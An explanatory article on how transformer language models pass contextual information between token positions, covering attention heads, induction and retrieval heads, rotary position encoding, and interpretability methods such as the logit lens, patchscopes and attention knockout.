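# How transformer language models move contextual information between token positions, and where that movement fails

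## Tokens, layers and what each position can read

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of the more likely fragments, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to produce the translation. Most language models since then have kept only the decoder.

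The network gives each token, or piece of text, its own column of computation, and the columns run in parallel. Predicting the next word well often requires information from much earlier in the text, which has to move from one column to another. Whether the model answers correctly depends heavily on whether that information arrives in time.

### From text to vectors and back

A tokenizer, a program separate from the model, first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. According to *VASAE* (2026), the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens in GPT-2-small, a 2019 model small enough for researchers to study layer by layer, and 128,256 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 for the company's open models. A token's position is its place in the input.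 A token that occurs twice has two positions, and the model keeps a separate vector for each.

A vector here is a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2-small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The model starts each position with the token's embedding, a vector learned in training and looked up in a table. Attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each embedding to mark its position. Later models supply the order in other ways.

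The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2-small and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Every layer has two parts:

- **Attention** lets a position take in a weighted mixture of content from other positions. It consists of many units, the attention heads, which work in parallel.
- **The MLP** (multilayer perceptron) processes each position on its own and moves nothing between positions. In the 2017 model it expanded a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and compressed the result back to 512.

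Each part of a layer adds its output to the position's vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Information a layer adds stays available to all later layers at that position unless one of them cancels it. The vector at one position after one layer is called a representation, or hidden state.

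After the final layer, the model converts the vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To predict the token that follows a prompt, the model uses only the final vector at the last position. Any information in the prompt that should affect the prediction therefore has to reach that position by the final layer.

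Elhage and colleagues show what attention contributes by considering a transformer with no layers. Such a model can only predict the next token from the current one. It can learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding only MLPs would not let it use context, because an MLP has access to a single position. In the standard design, attention is the only operation that makes tokens depend on one another (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026, *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*).

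In a decoder, a rule called the causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Each attention head computes a score for every position it might read, and the mask adds minus infinity to the scores of all later positions, so the softmax gives them a weight of exactly zero. As a result, the first token can influence every position in the text but can read only itself, while the last token can read everything. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the last token alone produces the next token.

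### What context does to a word

The embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans, so the model has to infer the word's meaning from its context. Contextualization is the process by which a token's representation takes in information from other tokens.

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) gives the example "John is going fishing, so he walks over to the bank", followed by a question about whether John can use a cash machine there. Because "fishing" comes before "bank", an attention head can copy information about "fishing" into the vector at "bank". Later layers can then use a vector that represents "bank" as a riverbank.

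Before that copying happens, the vector at "bank" may already lean toward one sense. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) compared vectors from two early models, BERT and GPT-2. In an ambiguous sentence, BERT's vector for "bank" was closer to those for "treasury" and "ATM" than to those for "shore" and "beach", and GPT-2's vectors showed a similar pattern. In such a model, a position that reads "bank" too early would pick up the wrong sense, which is worse than picking up none.

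### The reading rule

Write h(t, ℓ) for the representation at position t after layer ℓ, and h(t, 0) for the embedding. A standard transformer computes

h(t, ℓ) = F_ℓ [ h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1) ]

where F_ℓ stands for the attention and the MLP of layer ℓ together. In words: layer ℓ at position t can use only the outputs of layers below ℓ, at position t or earlier. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, express the same limit as a set. The past states within reach of layer ℓ at position t are the pairs (t′, ℓ′) with t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ. The direct input comes from layer ℓ−1 alone, but because the residual stream is a running sum, that input also carries what the lower layers added.

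The limit on positions comes from the causal mask, while the limit on layers comes from how keys and values are computed. Other positions read a position through its key and value vectors, which at layer ℓ come from its representation at layer ℓ−1 (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026, *The Recurrent Transformer*). Two positions can therefore interact at most once per layer. If one token must read a second, and a third must then read the result, each read takes a separate layer, so a model with 32 layers can perform at most 32 such successive reads in a single pass.

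Many recent models are not pure transformers in this sense. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, which has three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer, and Nemotron 3, which combines attention with Mamba, another recurrent type. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes recurrent layers that carry information forward in a running state instead of looking back at individual positions. Attention is therefore not the only thing that moves information in these models. The reading rule still holds, because a recurrent layer builds its state only from its own inputs up to the current position.

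### Earlier tokens stay as they are

Under this rule, later text can never change an earlier token's vectors. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, illustrate this with two sentences that both open with "She loves summer". One goes on to say that she dislikes the heat, the other that she likes the warm evenings. The vectors for the three opening words are identical in both sentences at every layer, because the words that differ come later.

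*Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "the old man the boat", a garden-path sentence, which leads the reader into a wrong first parse. Here "man" is a verb and "the old" are the people who do the manning. The model computes its vector for "man" from "the old man" only, and does not update it when "the boat" arrives. The model can still understand the sentence, because the position at "boat" can read all the earlier words and hold the corrected parse in its own vector. But any later position that reads "man" directly will get the uncorrected vector.

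Because the representations of past positions never change, a model can store their keys and values in a key-value cache, which saves a great deal of computation. Laus and colleagues divide the work into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In the decode phase, it computes vectors only for each new token, which reads the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports that the cache for a text of about 3,800 tokens takes up about 557 megabytes in Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers, or roughly 150 kilobytes per token. Commercial servers also reuse the cache between requests that begin with exactly the same tokens, which works because later tokens can't alter the vectors of earlier ones.

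### Deep results stay deep

The rule also limits how many layers can use a result. If a 32-layer model computes something at layer 20 of one position, later positions can read it only from layer 21 upwards, however far along in the text they are. That leaves them 12 layers in which to use it. No other position can read a result that forms in the top layer.

The model can return a result from a high layer to the lower layers only by writing it out as a token. That token's embedding enters at the bottom of the stack, where every layer of every later position can use it. Wang and colleagues calculate that a token drawn from a vocabulary of size V carries at most log₂ V bits, which is about 17 bits for the 128,256 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B. The vector it stands in for has 4,096 numbers. A short answer such as the name of a city fits easily, but a half-finished line of reasoning has to be written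 out in words, one token at a time. When a model writes out its intermediate steps before answering, later positions can process each step starting from the bottom layer.

### The cue, "bank" and the question in four layers

Take a model with four layers and a text of three positions: the cue "fishing", then "bank", then a question mark that stands for the whole question about the cash machine. The question mark is the last token, so its vector after layer 4 determines the answer. Suppose for now that "bank" reads the cue at only one layer, and that the question mark reads "bank" at only one layer.

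Suppose "bank" reads the cue at layer 2 and the question reads "bank" at layer 3. The question then receives the output of layer 2 at "bank", which already contains the cue, so the river sense reaches the question. If the order is reversed, the question reads "bank" at layer 2 and receives the output of layer 1, which contains only the word itself. "Bank" still takes in the cue correctly at layer 3, but too late for the question's read at layer 2.

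| After layer | Cue read first: vector at "bank" | Cue read first: vector at the question | "Bank" read first: vector at "bank" | "Bank" read first: vector at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bank, sense open | question | bank, sense open | question |
| 2 | bank + fishing | question | bank, sense open | question + bank, sense open |
| 3 | bank + fishing | question + bank + fishing | bank + fishing | question + bank, sense open |
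| 4 | bank + fishing | question + bank + fishing | bank + fishing | question + bank, sense open |

The route also fails if both steps happen at the same layer. If both happen at layer 3, the question receives what "bank" held after layer 2, before "bank" had read the cue. There are 16 ways to place the two steps in four layers, and this route delivers the cue only in the six where "bank" reads the cue at a lower layer than the one where the question reads "bank".

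However, the question can also attend to "fishing" directly, at any of the four layers, because the cue is at an earlier position. Its vector then holds both "fishing" and a still ambiguous "bank", and its own MLPs can combine the two. This works even at layer 4, since each layer's MLP runs after its attention. The question might also read "bank" again at layer 4, once the cue has reached "bank". Real models have many heads in every layer and can use several of these routes at once.

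A reversed order therefore closes one path and leaves others open. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model uses the others well, because it may have learned to work out a word's sense at that word's position and read the result from there. Lepori and colleagues propose that such reversals cause real errors, but they claim only that reading too early makes a wrong answer more likely.

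### Why the rule exists

Both halves of the rule serve training. Before 2017 the standard language models were recurrent networks, in which the state at each word depends on the finished state at the word before, so training had to go through a text one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence to avoid this. A transformer in training has the complete text, so it can compute layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2, and so on. For a 4,000-token text, a 32-layer model takes 32 sequential steps. It would take 128,000 if the bottom layer at each position had to wait for the top layer at the position before.

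The causal mask lets the model learn from every position in the same pass. Each position predicts the next token, and the mask prevents it from reading that token. Without the mask, the position predicting the tenth token could copy it from the neighbouring position, so the model would not learn to predict it.

Much of the reason for the limit on layers disappears when a trained model generates text, because it produces tokens one at a time anyway. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) observed in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that the higher-level representations of the past already exist at that point but go unused. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism six years later. The limit is still useful for the prompt, because it lets the model process thousands of tokens in parallel before it generates any text. An engineer also can't simply remove the limit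 from a finished model, because its bottom layer has only ever received token embeddings and the model hasn't been trained to use anything else there.

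## How an attention head picks a source and copies from it

Every attention head performs the same short calculation at every position. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so it performs this calculation 1,024 times for each token.

### One head, step by step

Let x_i be the representation that enters the layer at the reading position i, and x_j the one at a possible source j, where j is no later than i. The head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. (In many recent models, groups of heads share W_K and W_V to save memory.)

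1. Query: q_i = W_Q x_i, a short vector computed at the reading position.
2. Key: k_j = W_K x_j, a vector of the same length computed at each source.
3. Score: s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d, where d is the length of the query, often 64 or 128. The dot product is large when the query and the key point the same way.
4. Softmax: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), summed over all m up to i. The weights are positive and add up to one.
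5. Value: v_j = W_V x_j. The head mixes the values by weight, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
6. Output: o_i = W_O r_i, which the layer adds to the residual stream at i.

Suppose the position at "bank" reads from "John", "fishing" and itself. Let d be 4, so √d is 2, and let the query at "bank" be (2, 1, 0, 1). Each value vector has only two numbers, to keep the sums short.

| Source | Key | Dot product | Score | Weight | Value |
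|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | (0, 4) |
| fishing | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The mixture comes to about (2.9, 0.6). If W_O maps the first number to a direction in the residual stream that stands for water and the second to one that stands for people, the head adds a large water component and a small people component to "bank". The softmax magnifies differences between scores, so although the score for "fishing" is 2 higher than the score for "John", its weight is e², or about 7.4, times as large.

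A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head always reads from at least one token. Elhage and colleagues observed that when no source matches, heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is small, which adds almost nothing to the output. A high attention weight therefore doesn't prove that much information moved. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, rather than the weight alone.

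### Where to read and what to copy

Substituting the first steps into the later ones leaves two products of matrices:

s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d

o_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

Elhage and colleagues call the first product the query-key (QK) circuit and the second the output-value (OV) circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head reads, and the OV circuit determines what the head copies from there and how it writes that information. They illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which one runs a model that has only attention layers, records all its attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in choosing where to read.

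The split causes errors in models with a single layer. Once the attention weight is set, what a head copies depends only on the source. When a head attends from "in" to "keep", it can raise the probability of "mind", as in "keep in mind". If the same head also attends from "at" to "keep" to produce "keep at bay", it has to raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in both places, so it also favours "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of these small models.

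The two circuits also share limited capacity. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models of 0.6 billion parameters whose queries and keys differed in length from their values. On a set of long-input tasks, models with queries and keys of 512 numbers and values of 128 averaged 37.8 out of 100. With the lengths swapped, the average was 31.3, the same as for models with 128 everywhere. Longer values seem to be of little use to a head that can't pick out the right source. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just three training runs of each design and scores varied by several points between runs.

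The algebra also leaves open the possibility that the two circuits become related during training. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from the AI company Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained small substitute networks to imitate an attention layer. Units that learned jointly what to move and where to move it were somewhat easier to interpret than units that learned the content separately. They took this as a sign that what is moved and where it is moved are also linked in real models.

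### How heads build on one another

A head can use what heads in lower layers have written, and that earlier output can enter its calculation in three places.

If an earlier head has written to the reading position, its output changes the later head's query and therefore which source the later head attends to. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition. In K-composition, the earlier head's output changes the key at a source position, so the later head attends to that position because of something other than the word there. In V-composition, the earlier head's output becomes part of the value, which the later head copies to the reading position.

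Information moves from "fishing" to "bank" and then to the question about the cash machine through V-composition, in which two heads in series behave like one "virtual" head whose weights are the product of theirs. If "bank" attends to "fishing" with a weight of 0.67 and the question then attends to "bank" with a weight of 0.5, the information from "fishing" passes through both OV circuits and reaches the question with a weight of about 0.33.

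In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, V-composition hardly mattered, since removing all the virtual heads had little effect on the predictions. K-composition was the important kind. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have far more pairs of heads to combine. They later corrected a software error in their measurements and found more composition in the two-layer model than they had first reported.

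### The induction head

The induction head is the simplest known mechanism in which one head must read another's output. It continues a pattern that has already occurred, so after A B … A, it predicts B.

For example, a text might mention "Aunt Sally" and later repeat "Aunt". In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends to "Aunt" and adds information to the vector at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt". In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Aunt" forms a query that matches this information. The head therefore attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit raises the probability of "Sally" as the next token.

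The first step is necessary. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that before any attention has run, the vectors at "Sally" and at the second "Aunt" have nothing in common, so a query and a key have nothing to match. A one-layer model can copy a word it has seen only to places where general statistics make that word plausible, and it can't look up what followed "Aunt" last time.

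Elhage and colleagues tested the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The matrices also had the form the account predicts. The QK circuit, combined with the previous-token head, matched tokens to themselves, and the OV circuit copied tokens.

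Induction heads appear suddenly in training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small two-layer model whose error dropped to almost zero just as they formed. To check that the second layer was responsible, the researchers cut the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output, and accuracy fell by only 0.01 points, to 99.98%. The first layer contributed only by supplying information that the second layer used. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a similar jump across a range of models, which no scheduled change in the training settings explains. After the jump, the models became worse at predicting tokens that broke with an earlier pattern, as would be expected if they were relying on induction heads.

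### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues searched for heads that copy over much longer distances. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks the model about it. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as San Francisco's best activity.

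They gave each head a copy score. While the model writes out its answer, a head earns credit for a needle token if it puts its highest weight on that token at the moment the model produces the same token. With k for the set of tokens in the needle and g for those the head copied in this way,

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten depths. They counted any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. Only 3% to 6% of heads passed, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero.

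When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, by deleting their output, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. Models recalled part of the needle when a few retrieval heads were masked, for example the sandwich but not the park, and wrote fluent but false answers when more were masked.

Unmasked models sometimes failed too. When a model made something up, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the text. When it extracted the wrong passage, they were active but attended to the wrong place. Both are failures of the QK circuit. Masking these heads hardly changed Mistral-7B-Instruct's results when it answered questions directly, but clearly hurt them when it wrote out its reasoning first, which requires it to keep going back to the question.

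The copy score has a blind spot, because it ignores any head that finds the relevant passage without copying it word for word. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by how much attention the question's tokens give to the relevant documents:

QRscore = (1/|q|) × (sum of the weights from all question tokens to all tokens of the relevant documents)

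where |q| is the number of tokens in the question. Seventy examples from a realistic question-answering task were enough to rank the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Of the top 32 heads by this score, only 8 were also in the top 32 by the copy score. Masking the query-focused set destroyed needle retrieval almost completely, while masking the copy-based set did much less harm, even though the needle test was the very task used to find it.

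The two scores may pick up different stages of one process, with some heads marking the relevant passage as the model reads the question and others copying from it as the model answers. Zhang and colleagues don't claim this, and they say they can't fully explain why their heads work so well. Using the attention of 16 query-focused heads, they found 85.6% of the relevant parts of long chat histories, compared with 81.5% using 16 copy-based heads and 73.2% using all heads together. *DySCO* (2026) uses the query-focused heads in its method for adjusting attention during text generation.

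Retrieval heads can also be used to train a model. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, had a model answer ordinary instructions twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked, and trained it to prefer the answers it gave when intact. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 46.4 to 48.7 on a benchmark with 128,000-token inputs. Masking other heads instead raised it only to 47.2, so the choice of heads mattered. Qwen3-8B, whose retrieval scores are less concentrated in a few heads, gained 0.9 points, and masking random heads worked slightly better at that length.

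### Distance and rotary position encoding

Most open models now encode distance inside the score. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) splits the query and the key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its token's position. When the head takes the dot product, only the difference between the two angles remains. In the notation of Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, a query at position m and a key at position n give

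q_mᵀ M_(n−m) k_n

where M_(n−m) is a rotation that depends only on the distance. Each pair turns at its own speed. With 128 numbers per head and Llama-3.1's setting for the speeds, the fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 2.6 million.

A fast-rotating pair is useful for finding the previous token, but over thousands of tokens its angle could be anything, so it can't reliably raise the score of a distant source. Chiang and Yogatama tested this by masking numbers in the queries of retrieval heads while the models searched 20 documents for an answer. Masking the 16 fastest of 128 numbers left Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy at about 55%, but masking the 16 slowest cut it from 54% to 28%. With the slowest masked, accuracy fell from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first document, farthest from the question, but did not fall when it was in the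 last.

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) repeated the test with stricter controls. Bayram first masked retrieval heads to confirm that they matter. Masking 87 of them in OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on a needle test from 100% to zero, and masking 58 in Qwen2.5-7B cut it to 58%. Masking equal numbers of random heads changed nothing. Bayram then zeroed only the slowest-turning numbers in OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads.

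| Numbers zeroed per head (of 128) | Accuracy, slowest zeroed | Accuracy, random ones zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Zeroing the 16 slowest pairs in other heads of the same layers had no effect. In OLMo-2, the intervention barely affected prediction of ordinary text. In Qwen2.5, it did more general damage, so the slow pairs there are used for more than retrieval.

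To make a model work on longer inputs, developers often raise a setting called the base, which slows all the rotations. Bayram found no sign that this prevents retrieval heads from forming. LLaMA-2, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads, and LLaMA-3.1, with a base of 500,000, had 47. The two models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base.

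Bayram's results also depend heavily on how one detects the heads. Two reasonable detectors agreed on only 22% of the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the slow pairs in 31% of the detected heads had almost no effect, but zeroing them in all the detected heads lowered the score by 69 points. An experiment that covers too few heads can therefore miss a real mechanism. Most of these tests used texts of about 4,000 tokens, short by current standards, and all of them used artificial needles.

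### Why a head reads one source rather than another

Masking shows that a head matters without explaining what makes it choose a source. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method at Anthropic to answer that. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few "features" out of a large dictionary, many of which have a recognizable meaning. Because the attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions, it then splits into a sum over pairs of features:

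score = Σ_a Σ_b (strength of a at the reader) × (strength of b at the source) × (f_aᵀ W_QK f_b)

plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder misses. Here f_a and f_b are the directions of the two features, and W_QK is the QK circuit. The largest terms show which properties of the two positions drew the head's attention.

The method showed that induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku is less tidy than the textbook version. When the model completed "Aunt" with "Sally", the relevant heads responded to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" in the QK circuit only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, partly because other heads took over when the first ones stopped attending.

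Where a head attends can also convey information, apart from what it copies. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced both answers to heads that attend from the colour word to "banana". One group attends strongly when the colour suits the fruit, another when it doesn't, and each group's output favours the corresponding answer. Weakening "yellow" and adding "red" in these heads' queries flipped the answer from yes to no. The answer depended mainly on which heads attended to "banana", and much less on anything they copied from it.

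The method explains the score a head gives a source, but the weight on that source also depends on the scores of all the other sources, and the method can't automatically identify which of them mattered. Kamath and colleagues also left the influence of position for later work.

### What a head does outside the test

Researchers usually name an attention head after the task they found it through. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking whether such names fit what heads do on ordinary text. The tool shows where a head attends across many examples and breaks the head's attention scores and outputs down into features.

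Earlier work identified a head in Haiku that helps the model track line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, HeadVis showed that the head also connects pieces of words that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". The three uses form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. A sweep through the years then showed that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit the examples had not suggested.

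A second head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were of that kind. It seems to read whatever the model has marked as relevant to what comes next, including the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general behaviour, but they can't describe it precisely enough to test. Retrieval heads could well have a broader behaviour too, since the needle test and the copy score each measure only one kind of use.

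A single head may not be the right unit to study. When Jermyn and colleagues limited each unit of their substitute networks to one head, the networks needed two to four times as many active units to imitate the layer equally well. They concluded that many behaviours are spread over several heads.

Luger and colleagues also found a head that tends to connect places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences listing four cities in a country and one foreign city, the head attended most strongly from the country's name to the foreign city. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head was matching on features for Zambia at the position of "a", which the attention weights alone don't show. An earlier head had read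 the name of a Zambian charity and written those features there.

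## Methods for tracing information between positions

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked models to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer "Yoko Ono", a model has to work out that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then recall whom he married. Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that connects the two facts.

The two positions that matter most are "Imagine" and "is", the last token. The words "the performer of" come before "Imagine", so the model has the context it needs to identify Lennon at that position. It has to produce the answer at "is", so information about the song or about Lennon must move there from "Imagine" at some layer. Researchers can look for that movement in seven ways.

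| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Reads how strongly "is" attends to "Imagine" | "is" could have copied something from there |
| Logit lens | Turns a mid-layer vector at "Imagine" into word scores | The vector already favours the word "Lennon" |
| Patchscopes | Puts that vector into another prompt and generates text | The model can produce "John Lennon" from the vector |
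| Attention knockout | Stops "is" from reading "Imagine" at some layers | The answer depends on that read |
| Activation patching | Swaps in a vector from a prompt about another song | The vector carries something about the song that affects the answer |
| Back-patching | Moves a vector from a high layer to a lower one | More processing of that vector can produce the answer |
| Attribution graph | Splits the computation into features and traces their influence | A candidate chain of steps from "Imagine" to "Yoko" |

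### Attention weights

The method that takes the least work is to read the attention weights without changing the model. A researcher runs the prompt, records the weight each head at "is" assigns to every earlier position, and looks for heads with a high weight on "Imagine". Because "is" comes directly after "Imagine", no token in between could relay the title, so if every head at "is" assigned zero weight to "Imagine", the title could not affect the answer.

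A high weight proves much less. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much a feature at the source influences a feature at the reader through one head as

influence = a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) × A

where a_s and a_t are the strengths of the two features, v_s and v_t their directions, and A the attention weight. The bracket measures how well the content the head copies matches the feature at the reader. With equal feature strengths, a head with a weight of 0.9 and a bracket of 0.01 has less influence than a head with a weight of 0.1 and a bracket of 1. Even content that does arrive may go unused, because later layers can ignore it.

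### The logit lens and its successors

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's final step, the conversion of a vector into word scores, to a vector from an earlier layer:

p(t, ℓ) = softmax(W_U h(t, ℓ))

where W_U is the matrix that produces the scores. A researcher can apply it at "Imagine" after every layer and note where "Lennon" reaches the top of the list, then do the same for "Yoko" at "is". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this method on a 48-layer GPT-2. After layer 40, the vector for "Iron Man" gave high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

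The method assumes that middle layers represent words in the same way as the last layer. This is less accurate in earlier layers, so an early vector can encode Lennon without "Lennon" appearing among the top words. The tuned lens is meant to correct this with a learned map from each layer to the last. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final output on prompts that require unspoken intermediate steps. On the Lennon prompt, it could therefore show "Yoko" and miss "Lennon".

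The same paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in a layer's vector affects the model's current and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. Its readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in one token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refined version that groups similar vectors, fits a separate map to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

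Finding a concept in a vector doesn't show that the model uses it. The Anthropic researchers split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, one built from 16 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part held 6% to 7% of the variance. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of, say, a sport, and swapped in another sport before it answered. When they swapped only the first part, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the remainder, which held most of the variance, it did so in 5%.

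The model may also have information that the lens doesn't show. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective and the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens output. It did appear when the researchers asked the model to name the part of speech.

### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use the model itself to put a vector into words:

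1. Run the original prompt and record the vector at "Imagine" after, for example, layer 8.
2. Transform the vector if necessary, for instance to fit a different model.
3. Run a second prompt up to a chosen layer. Biran and colleagues used a list of names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) that ends in "x".
4. Replace the vector at "x" with the recorded one, run the remaining layers and generate text.

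If the model writes "John Lennon", the researcher counts the bridge entity as decodable at "Imagine" after layer 8. Patchscopes works at lower layers than the logit lens and can show how the representation of a name develops across layers. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", Ghandeharioun and colleagues got descriptions of Great Britain from the lowest layers, of the Great Depression from higher layers, and of Alexander from layers above those.

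Once moved, the vector can receive no more information from the original prompt. But the layers above the patch still run, and they can add information stored in their weights. If the vector held only the song title, those layers might recall who performed the song. Repeating the procedure with "Imagine" from a prompt that doesn't ask about the performer would test this. If Lennon appeared just as often, the result would not show that the model had begun to answer the question. Even if the vector encodes Lennon, that information may never reach the position at "is".

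Text generated from shallow layers is also noisy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, warn that it can accidentally match the name a researcher is looking for. They filter the output by sentence similarity and report results with and without the filter. False matches matter most when a study reports the earliest layer at which a name appears, because a single one at a low layer lowers that figure.

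Patchscopes requires no training in its simplest form. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a trained alternative that also turns vectors into written explanations.

### Attention knockout

Unlike the methods so far, attention knockout can change the model's answer to the original prompt. It tests whether that answer depends on one position attending to another, such as "is" attending to "Imagine". The researcher adds minus infinity to that attention score in every head of the chosen layers, just as the causal mask does for later positions, then measures how much the probability of "Yoko" drops or checks whether the answer changes.

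A model can spread a transfer over several layers, so researchers usually block a window of consecutive layers. Geva and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J, and Biran and colleagues blocked seven. If blocking layers 10 to 16 destroys the answer and blocking layers 20 to 26 doesn't, the model needs the transfer in layers 10 to 16. A wider window blocks more of the transfer but locates it less precisely.

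A small drop is hard to interpret because information can bypass the block. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that it may already have passed between the two positions at lower layers, which is partly why they chose windows. In longer prompts, information can also travel through intermediate positions. In "The performer of Imagine is married to", information about the title could move to "is" and "married" at low layers, and from there to the final "to". Blocking "to" from attending to "Imagine" would then miss the transfer.

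Knocking out a few heads can also make them look less important than they are, because other heads can compensate. In their experiment on "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues needed to alter fewer than half as many heads when they held the attention of all other heads fixed.

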